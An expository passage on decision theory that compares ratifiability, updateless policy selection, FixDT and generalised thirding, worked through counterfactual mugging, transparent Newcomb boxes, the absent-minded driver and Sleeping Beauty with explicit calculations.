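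Comparing improvement news also settles the choice between the nice demon's acts. Both are ratifiable, with margins of 1 and 2, so the agent should choose the one with the margin of 2. Her initial expectations don't affect this result, although they determine the choice under Harper's rule. Gallow considers it an advantage of his theory that its recommendations never depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act.

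An act can beat its rival by a larger margin and still be worth less. Suppose a predictor who is always right fills two boxes. If he expects the agent to take the first, he puts 100 in it and 99 in the second. If he expects her to take the second, he puts 10 in it and leaves the first empty. Taking either box is ratifiable, but the margin is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Gallow's comparison favours the second box, which gives her 10, and Schwarz's rule favours the first, which gives her 100.

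Gallow would not regard this as an oversight. He wants agents to ignore news about how good things were before they acted, and when the first box contains 100, nearly all of that was also available from the second box. For the same reason, his theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing has a margin of 5 and one-boxing a margin of −5 in Bell and colleagues' version. Grading removes the one-cent recommendation but doesn't narrow the gap between the ratifiable policy and the best policy there. Another drawback is that in some unusual cases with more than two options, Gallow's theory most prefers an act that would do less good than some alternative whatever the world is like. He defends this by arguing that the act seems rational in those cases.

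### Looking before betting

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz offers a different reason to favour ratifiability, based on free evidence. Savage proved within his own theory that an agent never expects to make a worse decision by first looking at free evidence. This result assumes that looking is not itself evidence about the state of the world. When it is, both CDT and EDT can advise against looking.

His example adapts a case that Patrick Maher published in 1990. A psychologist named Finkelstein has placed one coin in a white box and another in a black box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box lies heads up. She gains 1 if it does and loses 2 if it doesn't, so betting is worthwhile if she is more than two-thirds confident of heads. Before deciding, she may look in the white box for free. Finkelstein has predicted whether she will look, and he tends to leave the black box's coin heads up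 for people who do.

Suppose that the coin is heads with probability 0.9 if she looks and 0.1 if she does not, and that she begins undecided. The white coin provides such weak evidence that, if she looks, she will bet no matter what she sees. If she doesn't look, she won't bet.

| Value of | supposing she looks | supposing she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7 |
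| Not looking | 0 | 0 |

At her present probabilities, CDT averages the columns and values looking at −0.5, so it advises her not to look. Supposing that she looks, however, looking is worth 0.7 more than not looking, and it is therefore ratifiable. (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's own figures for a 90% reliable prediction are inconsistent. They make the agent 0.9 confident of heads if she looks, yet her confidence after looking averages only 0.6.)

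EDT goes wrong if Finkelstein has the opposite habit and leaves the coin tails up for people who look. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.1 if she looks and 0.9 if she does not. She would decline the bet and get 0 if she looked, but would bet with an expected gain of 0.7 if she did not, so under EDT she should not look. Looking is again ratifiable because, supposing she looks, the coin is probably tails, and betting without looking would be worth −1.7.

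Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that this holds in general. Let *B₀* be what she would do without looking, and let U_E(*B*) be the value of doing *B* by the beliefs she would have after looking and seeing *E*. After each possible observation, she takes the act that is best by those beliefs, so it must be at least as good by them as *B₀*. Averaging over the observations gives

Σ_E P(E | look) · max_B U_E(B) ≥ Σ_E P(E | look) · U_E(B₀)

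If we suppose that she looks, the left side is the value of looking and the right side is the value of not looking. Looking is therefore always ratifiable when the only alternative is not to look. The proof assumes that she revises her beliefs rationally, that looking does not change the payoffs, that the later bet is not evidence about the coin, and that she correctly predicts what she will do.

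The result shows that a strict ratificationist is always permitted to look, but it does not show that she is required to. In both of Finkelstein's experiments, not looking is also ratifiable. In some other cases, looking is the only ratifiable choice. Suppose the white coin always lies the same way up as the black one, and both are heads with probability 0.6 if she looks and 0.4 if she does not. Even on the supposition that she does not look, looking would be worth 0.4, because she would bet only when she was sure to win.

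Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether refined versions of ratificationism also permit looking in every case. The two experiments suggest that some do not. Schwarz's and Gallow's refinements choose between ratifiable acts, which strict ratificationism does not do, and each recommends not looking in one of the experiments. Schwarz's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest value on its own supposition. It recommends looking in the first experiment, where looking has a value of 0.7 and not looking has a value of 0, and not looking in the second, where the values are swapped. Gallow's comparison gives the opposite results. In the first experiment, looking has a margin of 0.7 and not looking has a margin of 1.7, so it recommends not looking. In the second, the margins are swapped, so it recommends looking.

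## What changes when a whole policy is chosen in advance?

An updateless procedure does not test acts for ratifiability. It has four steps:

1. List every policy, that is, every way of assigning acts, or odds over acts, to the observations the agent might make.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each policy on the supposition that she adopts it, using her prior, which is the set of probabilities she had before observing anything.
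3. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. Make an observation, look up the act that the policy assigns to it, and perform that act.

Nothing she observes at step 4 affects step 2. The learner that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem also compares candidate policies and then draws an act from the best one. But it revises its beliefs after each observation and repeats the comparison with the new beliefs, so it is not updateless.

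The number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two acts and ten possible observations, there are 1,024 policies that never randomise, and with twenty observations there are more than a million. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) covers agents who may forget what they have already done, and who must therefore choose each act with the same probability whenever a situation looks the same. Finding the best policy for such an agent is equivalent to maximising a polynomial in those probabilities. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by a given margin is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

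Comparing whole policies can avoid mistakes that come from choosing the best response to each observation separately. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and lets her ask for $10 or $20. He pays her only if he predicts that she would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Dai's original algorithm, which looked only for the best output for the input it had received, could lead her to settle for $10. If she expected to ask for $10 on tails, then $10 would also be her best answer on heads. His revised algorithm compares all four mappings from coin to answer and selects the most valuable one, which is to ask for $20 both times.

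### When a best policy exists

Cooper and colleagues prove that an ex ante optimal policy exists when there are finitely many acts and the dependence functions are continuous. The possible policies form a closed and bounded set, the expected utility of a policy changes continuously with its probabilities, and a continuous function on such a set has a maximum. This proof is simpler than the one for Halpern's theorem about ratifiable acts because it doesn't need a fixed point.

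A best policy can exist even where no act is ratifiable. In Halpern's case of the red and blue boxes, a one-cent fee for randomising left the agent with no ratifiable act. If she takes red with probability α and an infallible predictor matches her odds, she finds the $1,000 with probability 2α(1 − α). This is highest at α = 1/2, where her policy is worth $500 minus the cent. Taking either box for certain is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays the fee. The continuity argument does not cover this case, because the fee lowers a policy's value abruptly as soon as she randomises at all.

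Other discontinuities leave no best policy. Suppose a policy that performs some act with probability *p* is worth *p* when *p* is below 1, but worth 0 when *p* = 1. A policy with *p* = 0.9 is worse than one with *p* = 0.99, which is worse than one with *p* = 0.999, and so on. The agent can choose a policy whose value is as close to 1 as she likes, but no policy has a value of exactly 1.

In Halpern's example, the predictor puts $1,000 in the red box whenever he foresees that the agent will randomise. Taking red with probability *p* is worth $1,000 × *p* for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing at *p* = 1. So an updateless agent has no best policy, just as a ratificationist has no ratifiable act. The updateless agent can still settle for a policy whose expected value is within a dollar of $1,000.

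### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, an infallible predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She knows all of this in advance.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

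Before the toss, paying is the better policy. Then the coin lands tails and the predictor asks for his $100. An agent who updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so she expects to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing here, because conditional on tails, paying is not evidence of any good news. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she still gives heads a weight of 1/2, as she did before the toss.

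Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. If he predicts either policy correctly with probability *r*, paying is worth $5,000 × *r* − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *r*), so paying is better whenever *r* is above 50.5%.

Counterfactual mugging is harder for defenders of the best policy than Newcomb's problem, where they can point to the one-boxer's million. The agent who pays on tails does so knowing she will get nothing back. Her defenders can say that over many separate games, people who pay would average $4,950 a game and people who refuse would get nothing. That is a good reason to adopt the policy before a toss. The dispute is over whether it is still a reason once the only toss has come up tails.

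### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty if both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the large box contains $1,000,000 before she decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. A policy must therefore cover two observations, and the outcome depends on which of them the predictor considers. Under a "full-box rule", he fills the large box if he predicts that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing it full. Under an "empty-box rule", he fills it if he predicts that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing it empty. If he is infallible, her four policies earn the following amounts.

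| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the full-box rule, the best policies have her leave the $1,000 when she sees the million, because an agent who would take both finds the large box empty. Yet once she sees the million, both CDT and EDT recommend taking the $1,000 as well, for a total of $1,001,000, since she already knows what the boxes contain.

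Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the large box is empty and take both boxes if it is full. An infallible predictor will then always fill the large box, so she never has to leave with nothing. But if he is only 99% accurate, she will find the large box empty one time in a hundred, and her policy will require her to leave the $1,000 and get nothing. The policy's expected value in advance is still 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

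### Which earlier standpoint?

"In advance" can refer to many times, and the best policy may depend on which one the agent has in mind. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging studies the agent, makes his prediction and then tosses the coin. If she is sure she is not part of his prediction, the two theories recommend the following policies.

| When she judges | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before he studies her | Pay | Pay |
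| After his prediction, before the toss | Refuse | Pay |
| After tails | Refuse | Refuse |

Once the predictor has made his prediction, a commitment to pay has no good effects and an expected cost of $50, so CDT recommends against it. For EDT, the commitment remains good evidence about the prediction until the agent sees the coin.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar shift in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code before being copied will make itself cooperate, because the change will affect both copies. If it misses that chance, neither copy will later rewrite itself to cooperate, even if it can, because each treats the other's decision as independent of its own.

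They use a variant of their blackmail case to argue that an agent cannot fix this problem by planning early in its life. In "retro blackmail", the researcher has the agent's original source code and uses it to predict whether the agent will install a patch that makes it refuse to pay. The agent can install the patch after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. If it follows CDT, it treats his prediction as beyond its control. If he releases the virus, an agent with the patch would lose $150 million by refusing, while an agent without it would lose $100 million by paying. If the agent is certain that he predicts no patch, it would spend $49 million to avoid having one. The researcher can foresee that the agent won't install the patch, so he releases the virus.

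In the extreme case, the prediction is based on genes, and a causal planner two-boxes from any standpoint after her birth. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues note that one could imagine her choosing, before she was born, genes that would make her one-box. An evidential planner doesn't need to imagine this, because at any time before she learns what is in the box, adopting a plan to one-box is evidence that she has the genes of a one-boxer. Cooper and colleagues' evidential definition of ex ante value gives the same results as a causal definition applied from a standpoint early enough for all the dependence to be causal.

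An evidential planner still has to decide how much knowledge her prior should include. With an ordinary coin, she can use the probabilities she had before the toss. But suppose she faces a predictor who pays out if a distant digit of π is even and asks for money if it is odd. The digit was never a matter of chance, so the only earlier standpoint she can use is the one she had before she worked it out.

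*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017, on LessWrong) suggested a way to construct such a standpoint. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent then uses these rough probabilities to choose a policy for acting on the results of a much longer run. If the digit is too hard for the short run to compute, the agent chooses a policy of paying, and it pays even if the longer run shows that the digit is odd.

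It is hard to decide how long the short run should last. If it is too short, the agent chooses its policy using very poor beliefs, and if it is too long, the inductor computes the digit and the agent refuses. The post describes the method as "just a dirty trick" and offers no principle for setting the length. Martín Soto, commenting on abramdemski's post, argued that no general solution is possible, because an agent would already have to know which information it was better off ignoring.

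### Supposing that one's procedure chose differently

Step 2 of the updateless procedure requires a value for every policy, including those the agent will not adopt. It is unclear what it means to suppose that the agent adopts one of those. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an agent and its surroundings are deterministic, a complete enough description of them gives probability zero to every act but the one the agent will perform. Probabilities conditional on the other acts are then undefined, as are probabilities conditional on policies the agent will not adopt.

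Adding a little randomness ensures that the probabilities are defined, but not that they are useful. In one example, an agent is almost certain to perform the worse of two acts and would perform the better one only if cosmic rays disrupted its circuits. When the agent conditions on performing the better act, it infers that it has been damaged and should pay someone to reset it. The better act may therefore look worse, even though choosing it would not cause damage.

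The "Troll Bridge" problem in abramdemski's post is a more elaborate case. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, but only if the agent is crossing as one of its occasional random experiments. Crossing on purpose is therefore safe. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing really would lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. The agent concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays where it is. The post only sketches this proof, but its author expects that choosing a policy early would not help, because even the short run would eventually be long enough to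 find the proof.

Cooper and colleagues avoid these difficulties by starting with a dependence function that also covers the policies the agent will not adopt. This makes the expected values well defined, but someone has to supply the function. Soares and Fallenstein would derive it from the agent's algorithm. To evaluate cooperation in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent supposes that the algorithm outputs "cooperate" wherever it runs, which means that both twins cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how to reason from such a supposition. One could add logical connections to a causal diagram, but it is unclear how to draw them or what else should change when the algorithm's output changes.

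Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains what it means to suppose that an agent had a different decision theory, without using any logical connections. He represents a decision problem as a set of equations, each determining one variable from its causes, and includes the agent's decision theory as a variable. To make the supposition, one deletes the theory's equation, sets the variable to the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. He judges theories by imagining such a change across a whole population, perhaps through education. In the smoking lesion problem, teaching everyone a theory that recommends smoking would not give anyone the lesion, because the lesion does not depend on what people choose.

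This makes the question precise, but the answer depends on which equations the modeller writes. Teaching the agent to one-box changes the predictor's forecast if the forecast depends on her decision theory, but not if it depends only on her genes. The modeller still needs a view about how the prediction works to write the equations, and the theories disagree about which view is right for two copies of a program that have no causal influence on each other.

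### Whether policies and acts answer different questions

Some philosophers think that updateless theories don't really conflict with CDT and EDT, because which policy is best for transparent boxes is a different question from which act is best for someone who can already see a full box. William MacAskill expressed a similar view when he criticised functional decision theory. On this view, updateless choice would be EDT applied to policies instead of acts. An agent could accept both that paying is the best policy for counterfactual mugging and that refusing is the rational act after tails, just as causalists distinguish a valuable disposition from a rational act.

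An opponent can object that "she sees an empty box and must choose" does not fully describe a decision problem, because it leaves out how she came to see the empty box. To compare two procedures, one has to run each through the whole problem. With an infallible predictor and the empty-box rule, an agent who would leave the $1,000 in front of an empty box never sees one. Criticising her for that choice is then misleading, because her willingness to make it keeps her out of that position.

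This approach also lets us ask whether an agent's beliefs would be accurate if she followed a given procedure. Suppose everyone in the smoking lesion problem followed CDT and therefore smoked. Smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion, so an agent who relied on the usual statistics would be wrong about people like herself. It seems unfair to blame a decision theory for results that come from giving the agent false beliefs. But David Lewis wanted decision theory to also advise agents with imperfect self-knowledge, who may well have false beliefs about what they will do.

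If accuracy is required, the requirement could be strict or weak. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor may imagine the agent seeing tails when the coin has landed heads. Under a strict requirement, any agent who sees tails, real or imagined, must allow that she may be imaginary. An agent who updates might then pay to benefit her real counterpart. Under a weaker requirement, the imagined agent can be certain of tails, and then only an updateless agent pays. Which theory does better therefore depends partly on which requirement is chosen.

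Another argument against keeping the two questions apart is that an agent's decisions should work together. If she adopts a policy of paying and then refuses after tails, her later decision defeats the purpose of her earlier one. This is persuasive if she cares throughout about the average over both ways the coin could land, because paying is then better by the standard she uses at both times. But if after tails she wants only to have as much money as possible in the actual world, her earlier and later selves have different aims. Paying then benefits the earlier self at the later one's expense, and the argument doesn't settle what she should do because it applies only to decisions with a common purpose.

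Updateless theories also have a drawback, because they require an agent's prior as well as her current beliefs. CDT and EDT require only her current beliefs and, for CDT, her views about causes. An agent who has forgotten her prior, or who never had beliefs about a possibility until she encountered it, may have nothing to use in step 2.

It is also unclear why an updateless agent should maximise expected utility at all. Many people argue for doing so on the grounds that an agent's choices should be consistent. They point out, for example, that an agent who follows some other rule may reverse an earlier choice at a loss. But an updateless agent chooses only once, when it picks a policy, so its choices can't conflict. In counterfactual mugging, it could choose the policy of refusing to pay, which has the better worst case, and stick to it as firmly as it would to a policy of paying. Defenders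 of expected utility can reply that their axioms apply to the agent's preferences among all the policies it might be offered, not only to the choices it actually makes. They would then need to justify those axioms without relying on the losses that come from reversing a choice.

### Choosing among self-consistent beliefs

FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, is a proposal in which the agent chooses what to believe instead of choosing a policy. It grew out of work by Scott Garrabrant, who named it, and several others. The agent begins with a function *b* that takes any set of probabilities she might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if she adopted them. She must choose probabilities *p* that are self-consistent:

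b(p) = p

Among these fixed points, she takes the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone's chance of leaping across a chasm equals her confidence that she will make it. Every level of confidence is then self-consistent, and the best is certainty that she will make it. At least one fixed point exists if *b* is continuous and there are finitely many possibilities to assign probabilities to.

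Acts enter the theory as events that depend on the agent's beliefs. For Newcomb's problem, suppose she one-boxes with exactly the probability *p* that she gives to one-boxing, and an infallible predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. Any *p* is self-consistent provided that she also gives probability *p* to the box's being full. Her expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000 + $999,000 × p

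so FixDT selects *p* = 1. She believes that she will one-box and that the million is there, and both beliefs are true. With the 75% predictor, she must believe that the box is full with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and *p* = 1 is again best, with an expected payoff of $750,000. In both versions FixDT agrees with the ex ante optimal policy.

A ratifiable policy is also a fixed point, but of the best-response function. It must be the best response to the beliefs that come with it, while FixDT requires only that those beliefs be accurate. The difference disappears if her body instead does whatever CDT recommends given her beliefs. She will then take both boxes for certain, so *p* = 0 is the only self-consistent belief and FixDT has to select it.

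FixDT is not automatically updateless. If an agent in counterfactual mugging has already updated on tails and will pay with whatever probability *p* she assigns to paying, then every *p* is self-consistent. Her expected payoff is −$100 × *p*, so the best fixed point is *p* = 0, and she refuses. To get the updateless answer, she would have to choose, before seeing the coin, her beliefs about what she would do on tails.

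She may also fail to learn which beliefs are self-consistent. Suppose she plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and is unsure between two hypotheses about *b*. The true one says that whatever probability she gives to one-boxing will be accurate, so b(p) = p. The false one says that the accurate probability is always half of whatever she believes, so b(p) = p/2. If she gives the true hypothesis a weight *w* below 1, her combined function is

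w × p + (1 − w) × p/2 = p × (1 + w)/2

and its only fixed point is *p* = 0. She therefore takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Both hypotheses predicted exactly this, so the result gives her no reason to change their weights. However small the weight of the false hypothesis, she goes on earning $1,000 a round when she could be earning $1,000,000.

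## Is the best policy ratifiable when the agent has exact copies?

With the 75% predictor, one-boxing for certain is the best policy, and two-boxing for certain is the only ratifiable one. That result assumed that the agent knows she is the person in front of the boxes. Suppose instead that the predictor predicts her choice by running an exact copy of her. The copy faces the same choice with the same evidence, so the agent can't tell whether she is the copy. If she divides her confidence between the two positions by a rule called *generalised thirding*, one-boxing becomes ratifiable. The rule makes the best policy ratifiable in any problem where all the dependence comes from exact copies that share her aims.

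### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

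Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes the two standard answers. "Halfers" say 1/2, because that was her credence on Sunday and she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Generalised thirding extends the thirders' method to other problems. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the agent occupies position *s*, given her policy. Her credence that she is now at *s* should be

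P(s) = N(s) / Σ N(s′)

where the sum runs over every position that she cannot distinguish from *s*. Beauty has three possible positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. She expects to occupy each of them 1/2 times, for a total of 3/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, had already adopted this rule under the name "consistency". They point out that it resembles Bayes' theorem only in notation, since the expected numbers can add up to more than 1. Other writers call the rule the self-indication assumption, or SIA.

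### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, which has no coin toss, a man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

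If he cannot randomise, he never gets home. He plans to continue, which takes him to the motel and earns 1, because planning to exit would take him off at the first exit and earn 0. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the motorway now would be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If he plans to exit instead, he knows when he reaches an exit that it is the first, and he would do better to continue just this once, so neither plan is ratifiable.

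Now let him continue with probability *p* at each exit, randomising afresh each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the policy is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. To test the policy, suppose that he follows it and has come to an exit. He expects to visit the first exit once and the second 2/3 times, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(5/3) = 3/5. His options are then worth

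exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

continuing: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The bracket is his expected payoff if he passes the first exit now and follows his policy at the second. The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the policy, which makes it ratifiable. At any other probability, one option is better.

| Probability of continuing | Credence in first exit | Exiting | Continuing | Value in advance |
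|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Oddly, the driver values the best policy at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road, although he always knew that he would come to an exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to commentaries, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern called this an "expectation paradox". The driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip before leaving, but would refuse it at an exit. The values differ because a trip that passes both exits counts twice in his credences, and no such trip ends in the disastrous area. This affects the value of the whole policy, but exiting and continuing remain tied.

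### Why the best policy passes

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the same thing happens in every finite problem of this kind. Their proof compares a single change of act with a small change of policy.

Suppose that the agent's policy sometimes selects act *a*, and that she moves a small probability ε from *a* to another act *b*. Each time she has to choose, there is now a chance of ε that she does *b* where she would have done *a*. Let U(*b*, *s*) be her expected payoff if she does *b* at position *s* and follows the original policy everywhere else. The value of her policy in advance then changes by approximately

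ε × Σ N(s) × [U(b, s) − U(a, s)]

The approximation leaves out cases where the change affects two or more of her choices, because their probability is on the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small.

Now let N be the total of the N(s). Under generalised thirding her credence in *s* is N(s)/N, so the sum above is N times the credence-weighted average of U(*b*, *s*) − U(*a*, *s*). That average is the difference between the causal expected utilities of the two acts. Therefore

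slope of the ex ante value from *a* towards *b* = N × [U(b) − U(a)]

If *b* were causally better than an act the policy uses, the slope would be positive, and she could improve the policy by shifting a little probability to *b*. But an ex ante optimal policy cannot be improved, so it uses only acts that are causally best given that policy, which makes it ratifiable.

We can check the formula against the driver's table. At *p* = 1/2, continuing is better than exiting by 0.667, and the driver expects to visit 1.5 exits. Raising *p* to 0.51 should therefore add about 0.01 × 1.5 × 0.667 = 0.01 to the policy's value. V(0.51) is 1.2597, an increase of 0.0097. The difference of 0.0003 comes from the rare trips on which the change affects his choice at both exits.

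Thirding is needed because a small change of policy takes effect at each position in proportion to how often the agent is there, and other credences would weight the positions differently. A halfer, for example, gives each complete trip its ordinary probability and then divides that probability equally among the exits reached on that trip. At *p* = 2/3, this makes the driver 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

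Several people later arrived at related results. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential ones halfers, partly using Dutch books (sets of individually acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss). Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) reached the theorem by starting from updateless decision theory (UDT). Taylor's agents can make many different observations but remember none of them, and must choose based on the current one. Every policy an updateless agent could select in such an environment is ratifiable under thirding. A commenter on the post pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already reached the theorem.

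Taylor's version covers counterfactual mugging if the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent and asking it for $100. Suppose he does so only when the coin lands heads. Exactly one agent hears the request whichever way the coin lands, so an agent who hears it should think it 50% likely that she is the copy. If she is the copy, paying earns the real agent $10,000. Otherwise, it costs her $100. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 more than refusing. This equals the difference in expected value between the two policies before the coin is tossed, because the expected number of agents who hear the request is 1. CDT favours paying even after she updates on everything she observes, because she can no longer infer from the request that the coin landed tails.

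The theorem also gives another way to show that ratifiable acts exist, without a fixed-point argument. These problems always have a best policy, which must be ratifiable. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several forgetful players and proved that such equilibria always exist in these games too.

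### Whether a departure is a one-off

The proof assumes that when the agent considers a different act, she holds fixed what she does on every other occasion. The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this assumption in their commentary on the driver. They argued that at one exit he can determine only what he does there, and that he would have to believe in a kind of magic to think he also controls what he does at the other exit.

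Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption plausible but not compulsory. The driver will be in exactly the same situation if he comes to another exit, they reply, so it is just as mysterious why he should regard a change of mind as a one-off. If he instead assumes that his new choice will also govern any later exit, the best policy fails. With a credence of 3/5 in the first exit, switching to a plan that continues with probability 1/3 from now on would be worth

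3/5 × V(1/3) + 2/5 × (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4) = 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8

which is more than the 1.6 he expects from keeping to his policy. The only policy he would never want to replace in this way continues with probability 4/9, and in advance it is worth just 1.19.

In their reply to the commentaries, they turn this into a test. At each exit, a program shows the driver the best policy, and he may then erase the program and install another that will run automatically from that point on. He calculates that he should sometimes erase it, which seems to show that following the best policy is not rational.

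But a driver who can actually do this has an additional option, and never using it is no longer the best policy. Suppose that at each exit he installs the 1/3 program with probability *n*. Judged in advance, his plan is then worth 4/3 + *n*/3 − 2*n*²/3, which reaches its maximum of 1.375 at *n* = 1/4. The new program serves as a crude memory, because it makes his behaviour at the second exit depend on what he did at the first. So a driver who has the option is right to want to install the program, and the theorem still applies when the problem includes that option. A driver without the option gets 1.19 if he reasons as though he had it.

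Piccione and Rubinstein do not settle on a resolution. They observe that Savage's framework treats states as independent of acts, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, and therefore on the policy he is now assessing. The ratifiability test avoids this problem by holding his credences fixed.

### Ratifiable policies that do badly

The converse of the theorem is false, since a ratifiable policy need not be the best one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues restate the exact condition, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. When all dependence comes from exact copies, a policy is ratifiable under thirding if and only if the slope of the ex ante value is zero or negative in the direction of every act. Such conditions are called first-order because they concern only the slope. The highest point on a curve satisfies them, but a lower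 peak, a level stretch or the bottom of a valley may satisfy them too.

Conitzer's game "Three Awakenings" has examples of several of these. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with no memory of earlier days, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. If she presses Right with probability *r*, her policy is worth

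V(r) = 200 + 300r − 1,200r² + 800r³

| Probability of Right | Value in advance | Slope towards Right | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | 300 | no |
| 0.146 | $220.71 | 0 | yes |
| 0.854 | $79.29 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | $100 | 300 | yes |

The best policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires, but so is the worst. Always pressing Right is ratifiable because an agent who presses Right on the other two days would get nothing instead of $100 by pressing Left today.

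In his own analysis, Conitzer does not let Beauty randomise, and assumes she is sure that she does the same thing on both of the other days. Pressing Right then gains her $100 whatever she does on the other days, so she ends up with $100 when she could have had $200. Nobody disputes her beliefs, which give each day a credence of 1/3. Conitzer concludes that a bad outcome doesn't show that an agent's credences are mistaken. He then adds a biased coin that leads to this game 99% of the time, and otherwise to one in which each press of Left pays $100. If Beauty swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn more, although her beliefs would clearly be wrong.

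The same warning applies to good outcomes. Causal decision theorists have a reason to like thirding because it makes the best policy ratifiable, but this does not prove that thirders are right about what Beauty should believe.

The problem in Three Awakenings arises because the effect of one press depends on the others. Conitzer proves that this problem disappears in "additive" games, where each awakening contributes separately to the total payoff and no act affects how often the agent wakes or what she observes. In these games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her ex ante payoff. The ex ante value changes at a constant rate as she shifts probability between two acts, so if no small change improves her policy, no large change does either.

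Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example of a ratifiable policy that is not even a local peak. An agent chooses L, C or R, may have to choose among them again without remembering that she has done so, and later chooses X or Y. If *l*, *r* and *x* are the probabilities of L, R and X, her policy is worth

5 × l × r × x + r × (1 − x)

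The policy of always choosing C and then X is worth nothing, but it is ratifiable because the reward of 5 requires both an L and an R, so she earns nothing by departing from C once. If she instead chose L and R with probability ε/2 each, she would earn 5ε²/4 on average. The slope of this average at ε = 0 is zero, so testing one departure at a time does not reveal the gain. The best policy is to choose L and R with equal probability and then X, which is worth 1.25.

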